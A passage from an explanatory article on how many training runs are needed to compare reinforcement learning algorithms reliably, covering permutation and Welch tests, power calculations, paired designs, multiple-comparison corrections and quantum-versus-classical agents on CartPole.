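5 agents each:  2/252 = 0.008
```

With three agents per algorithm, no result can be significant at the 5% level, even 100% against 0%. With four, a result is significant only if every agent of one algorithm scores higher than every agent of the other, because the next most extreme grouping gives p = 4/70 = 0.057. DeRieux and Saad's frozen lake comparison used four agents per algorithm, so by this test the difference would be significant only if every quantum agent scored higher than every C51 agent. We can't tell from the two published averages whether that happened.

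A t-test can give a p-value below 0.05 with three agents per algorithm, but only because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and three scores are too few to check that.

### How many agents a comparison needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of agents needed per algorithm is approximately

*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between agents and Δ is the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 20 points:

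```
20-point difference:  15.7 × (20/20)² = 15.7,   so 16 agents each
10-point difference:  15.7 × (20/10)² = 62.8,   so 63 agents each
5-point difference:   15.7 × (20/5)²  = 251.2,  so 252 agents each
```

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of agents needed. The formula treats σ as known, and estimating it, as a t-test does, adds about one agent per algorithm. At a minute per training run, the 126 runs for the 10-point comparison would take about two hours.

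These numbers also depend on measuring each agent's success rate exactly. With 200 test episodes per agent, the 10-point comparison needs 65 agents per algorithm instead of 63, and with 20 test episodes it needs 79.

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) measured power by simulating thousands of comparisons. The table shows their results for bell-shaped scores and Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different standard deviations. The column headings give their relative effect sizes of 0.5, 1 and 2 in points, using the 20-point standard deviation.

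| Agents per algorithm | 10-point difference | 20-point | 40-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |

For the 10-point difference, power reaches 69% with 50 agents per algorithm and 94% with 100, which is consistent with the formula's estimate of 63. With three agents per algorithm, a significant result is about as likely as if A and B were equal.

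A significant difference found in a small study is usually larger than the true difference. With five agents per algorithm and a measured standard deviation of 20 points, the averages must differ by at least 2.306 × 20 × √(2/5) ≈ 29 points to be significant. A study of A and B that reached this threshold would report a difference about three times the true one.

### Significant differences between identical algorithms

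In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) drew attention to how misleading five runs can be. They ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave *t* = −9.09 and *p* = 0.0016.

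The split reported by Henderson and colleagues shows that two groups of five runs can differ greatly, but not how often they do. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and they do not explain how they chose theirs. Putting the five best runs in one group would give *p* = 0.008 in a permutation test, whatever the algorithm.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, repeated the demonstration with five runs each of "Algo1" and "Algo2" on the same kind of robot. They found a significant difference (*p* = 0.031), although both names referred to the same algorithm. To measure how often this happens, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time and a bootstrap test about 10% of the time.

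They also compared two real variants of an algorithm. In a pilot study with five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905 and the standard deviations 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.1). They calculated that a test with five runs each had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of this size, and that ten runs each would reduce this to 19%. With ten runs each, they found a significant difference (*p* = 0.0037). They assumed a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The formula for a two-sided test gives 12 runs each instead of ten.

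A small pilot study is a risky basis for choosing the number of runs, because it can underestimate the standard deviation. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, the comparison needs 17 runs per algorithm, but a plausible underestimate gives 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main study than the calculated number.

### Which tests hold up with few agents

The 2019 paper compared six tests on bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked scores, and on 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. Welch's test was among the most reliable, though its false positive rate rose to about 10% in some comparisons with skewed scores. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01. They advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 agents per algorithm and the permutation test with fewer than ten. Rank-based tests did badly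 when one algorithm's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetrical, and larger samples made this worse.

Their warning about permutation tests may apply more to their program than to the method. An exact two-sided test can't reach the 5% level with three agents per algorithm, yet their test did in 12% of simulations with a relative effect size of 0.5. Perhaps the program did not count the actual grouping among the equally extreme ones, which would make the smallest possible p-value zero.

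The estimate for the two real algorithms also needs correcting. The paper says that tests of averages need 10 to 15 runs per algorithm to detect the relative effect size of 0.93. But the results table lists a power of 11% for a rank test with two runs each, which is impossible, so the column headings were probably mixed up. With the headings corrected, Welch's test needs between 15 and 20 runs, which agrees with the formula's estimate of 19 (15.7/0.93² ≈ 18.2, rounded up).

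Patterson and colleagues, by contrast, recommend the bootstrap as the default and a t interval only if the scores look bell-shaped. With three to ten agents, the advice against the bootstrap is more convincing, because bootstrap intervals from so few agents often miss the true average. But avoiding all assumptions about the shape of the scores requires many more runs. In one comparison of DQN with another algorithm, Patterson and colleagues needed 30 runs to detect a difference with the bootstrap and as many as 1,000 with the conservative Bernstein interval.

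### Quantum and classical agents on CartPole

Researchers in quantum reinforcement learning have used many runs to retest claims that were based on few. In most of this work, a quantum circuit with adjustable parameters replaces some or all of the agent's neural network, and an ordinary computer simulates the circuit. Several papers have claimed that such agents beat classical ones on CartPole with fewer parameters. In *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, Ufrecht and colleagues (2025) object that these claims rest on a small number of training runs and on comparing learning curves by eye.

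They propose comparing algorithms by *sample complexity*, the number of training steps an algorithm needs to become good enough, reliably enough. The user chooses two numbers. The first, ε, sets how far below the maximum a score may fall. On CartPole, ε = 0.05 requires an average of at least 475 steps. The second, δ, is the share of training runs that must reach this level. For *N* runs, let *P̂*ₜ be the share of agents at or above the level after *t* training steps. The estimate of sample complexity is then

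*Ŝ* = the number of training steps *t* at which *P̂*ₜ < δ

Suppose a researcher trains 100 agents, tests them after every 2,000 training steps and sets δ = 0.9. Fewer than 90 agents reach an average of 475 in each of the first 20 tests, and again in the 25th, when several agents get worse. At least 90 reach it in every other test. The estimate includes all 21 tests that fell short, which gives 21 × 2,000 = 42,000 steps. The "episodes until solved" figure leaves out later relapses because it stops at the first success.

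This estimate needs many runs, though. With five agents, *P̂*ₜ can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so δ = 0.9 requires all five to reach the level, and one bad run is enough to change the result. If too few agents ever reach the level, the estimate is the length of training, and the true number could be much higher.

Meyer and colleagues then define one algorithm as outperforming another on a task if its sample complexity is significantly lower for at least one combination of ε and δ and not significantly higher for any combination. The second condition prevents a researcher from picking a threshold that happens to favour one algorithm. They bootstrap whole training runs, take the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting estimates, and call a difference significant if the two algorithms' ranges don't overlap.

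For a single comparison, requiring the two ranges not to overlap is stricter than the usual 5% test. If both estimates follow a bell curve with the same standard error *s*, their ranges separate only when the estimates are 2 × 1.645*s* = 3.29*s* apart. The standard error of the difference is 1.41*s*, so this gap is 2.33 standard errors, or *p* ≈ 0.02. But checking many combinations of ε and δ makes it more likely that at least one gap arises by chance, and the rule doesn't become stricter to compensate.

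On CartPole, Meyer and colleagues used a basic policy-gradient algorithm, tuned both the quantum and the classical versions, and trained 100 agents per setting. The models had between about 30 and 17,000 adjustable numbers. The best quantum model used four simulated quantum bits, and the best classical one had a single hidden layer of 16 units. The quantum model was competitive for nearly all combinations of ε and δ, but with ε = 0.05 the ranges sometimes overlapped, so the gap was not always significant. This is stronger evidence that the quantum model was about as good as the classical one than that it was better. Meyer and colleagues add that even a clearly better result would not have shown a quantum advantage, because an ordinary computer can easily simulate circuits this small.

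The method can also detect differences. On a task created for the paper, choosing which antenna should serve a moving phone, part-quantum models needed significantly fewer training steps than classical networks of similar size. Much larger classical networks did about as well as the part-quantum models. All the paper's results together took about 40,000 processor-core hours to produce.

An independent paper with the same title by Kruse, Coelho and colleagues (2025) compared quantum algorithms only with one another, on grid worlds that included the non-slippery frozen lake. They ran each algorithm ten times and plotted averages with standard deviations. In one experiment they removed entanglement, the link between quantum bits that makes a circuit hard to simulate. One version of the modified circuit did almost as well as the original with Q-learning but worse with a policy-gradient algorithm,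 and Kruse and colleagues concluded that performance did not mainly depend on entanglement. By the sample-size formula, ten agents per algorithm give 80% power only for differences of at least √(15.7/10) ≈ 1.25 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss in performance.

### Pairing the agents

A researcher can sometimes get more from the same number of runs by giving both algorithms the same conditions. Suppose a researcher trains one agent with each algorithm on each of six randomly generated lakes, with these invented success rates:

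| Lake | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 64 | 35 | 72 | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 27 | 60 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| Difference | 11 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Some lakes are much harder than others, so both algorithms' scores vary widely, but A's lead over B hardly changes. The two ways of analysing the results give very different intervals:

```
two separate groups:  10 ± 2.228 × 9.18 = −10 to 30 points
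six differences:      10 ± 2.571 × 0.77 = 8 to 12 points
```

Pairing helps more when the correlation ρ between the paired scores is higher. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the earlier example needs 63(1 − ρ) pairs instead of 63 agents per algorithm. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of training runs.

Sharing environment seeds is most useful when a seed determines something that affects both algorithms in the same way, such as a random map or a difficult starting state in the modified CartPole, where the pole can start near its failure angle. In Reveron-Fonseca's tests, both designs faced the same 64 maps, so differences in difficulty that affected both equally cancelled out of the comparison. Sharing seeds helps little on the standard frozen lake, which has only one map. Two agents with the same slip seed soon stand on different squares, where the same random number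 has a different effect.

Pairing runs by training seed is less reliable. If two algorithms have networks of different sizes, or draw random numbers in a different order, a seed that is lucky for one may be unlucky for the other. Colas and colleagues treat training runs as unpaired in all their tests. A researcher who pairs runs by seed should check that the paired scores are correlated.

With very few agents, pairing can make a difference between the algorithms harder to detect. Three pairs give only three differences, so the t multiplier rises from 2.776 to 4.303, and the interval is typically narrower only if the correlation is above about 0.58. In a permutation test on paired scores, the researcher can only swap the two labels within each pair, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements for *n* pairs. The smallest p-value for five pairs is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, compared with 0.008 for two separate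 groups of five. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

### Asking fewer questions

Each additional comparison is another chance of a false positive. If a researcher makes ten independent comparisons between equally good algorithms, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it reduces power, so detecting the same 10-point difference takes more agents:

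| Comparisons | Threshold for each | Agents per algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (two algorithms) | 0.05 | 63 |
| 10 (every pair of five algorithms) | 0.005 | 107 |
| 28 (every pair of eight algorithms) | 0.0018 | 126 |

With five agents per algorithm, a permutation test can't pass the corrected threshold for ten comparisons, because its smallest p-value is 0.008.

Comparing whole learning curves raises the same problem. Colas and colleagues suggest fixing a rule in advance, for example that one algorithm is better if more than 50 of the last 100 measurements differ significantly. On average, 5 of the 100 would differ significantly by chance, so the probability of reaching 50 is at most 5/50 = 10%. Halving the significance threshold for each measurement lowers this bound to 5%.

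Jordan and colleagues measured how many runs a large comparison needs, even when every task is small. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 classic tasks, including cart-pole and several grid worlds, and treated the results of these more than 37 million runs as the truth. From these runs they drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm and task, and calculated a bootstrap interval for each algorithm's combined score. They wanted all eight intervals to be correct at once in 95% of studies. They divided the error allowance by 8 × 14 = 112, because dividing it by 8, the number of intervals, had led to too many failures.

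The paper is inconsistent about how many seeds this took. For a score that weights all tasks equally, the text gives the minimum of 100 mentioned earlier, but the plot's caption gives 50. The caption gives 100 for another scheme, which chooses the task weights so that no algorithm can come first just because the weights suit it. The higher number is the safer choice. Reliable intervals can still be too wide to tell the algorithms apart. With 100 seeds and equal weights, they averaged 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

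Comparing fewer algorithms generally made it easier to identify the best one, unless the remaining ones performed similarly. Using more tasks also reduced uncertainty about the overall ranking. A researcher limited to 20 runs will therefore usually learn more by comparing two algorithms on one measure, chosen in advance, than by comparing five algorithms with four runs each.

When even a second training run is impractical, Jordan and colleagues suggest studying a question that needs only one. To compare two exploration methods, for example, a researcher can pause training and save the state, continue briefly with one method, measure the change, then return to the saved state and repeat with the other. This is also a paired comparison, because both methods start from the same agent. It shows how the methods affect learning within that run, but not how a new run would turn out.

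### When a few agents are enough

Researchers sometimes reply that a large difference doesn't need many agents, which is true by the formula if the difference is large compared with the variation between agents. The difference between Li and colleagues' rewritten algorithm for the robot arm and the original doesn't meet this condition. The rewritten algorithm's average return was 141 times the original's, but almost all of that came from one of its three agents. Its average was 958 above the original's, and the standard error of its average is about 961, so the gap would be about one standard error even if the original's average were known exactly.

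The comparison is clearer for the five hypothetical Q-learning agents on the frozen lake. Their success rates averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, while the calculated rate for random moves was 1.4%. The gap is about 55 standard errors, so five agents seem to be plenty for this comparison.

Even if all five agents tested succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, by the earlier calculation. If 45% of Q-learning agents never reached the goal and the rest averaged 73%, the overall average would be 0.55 × 73% ≈ 40%. That is far above the 1.4% for random moves, so Q-learning would still beat them. But it would not beat an algorithm known to average 60%, even though the measured gap of 13 points is ten times its standard error.
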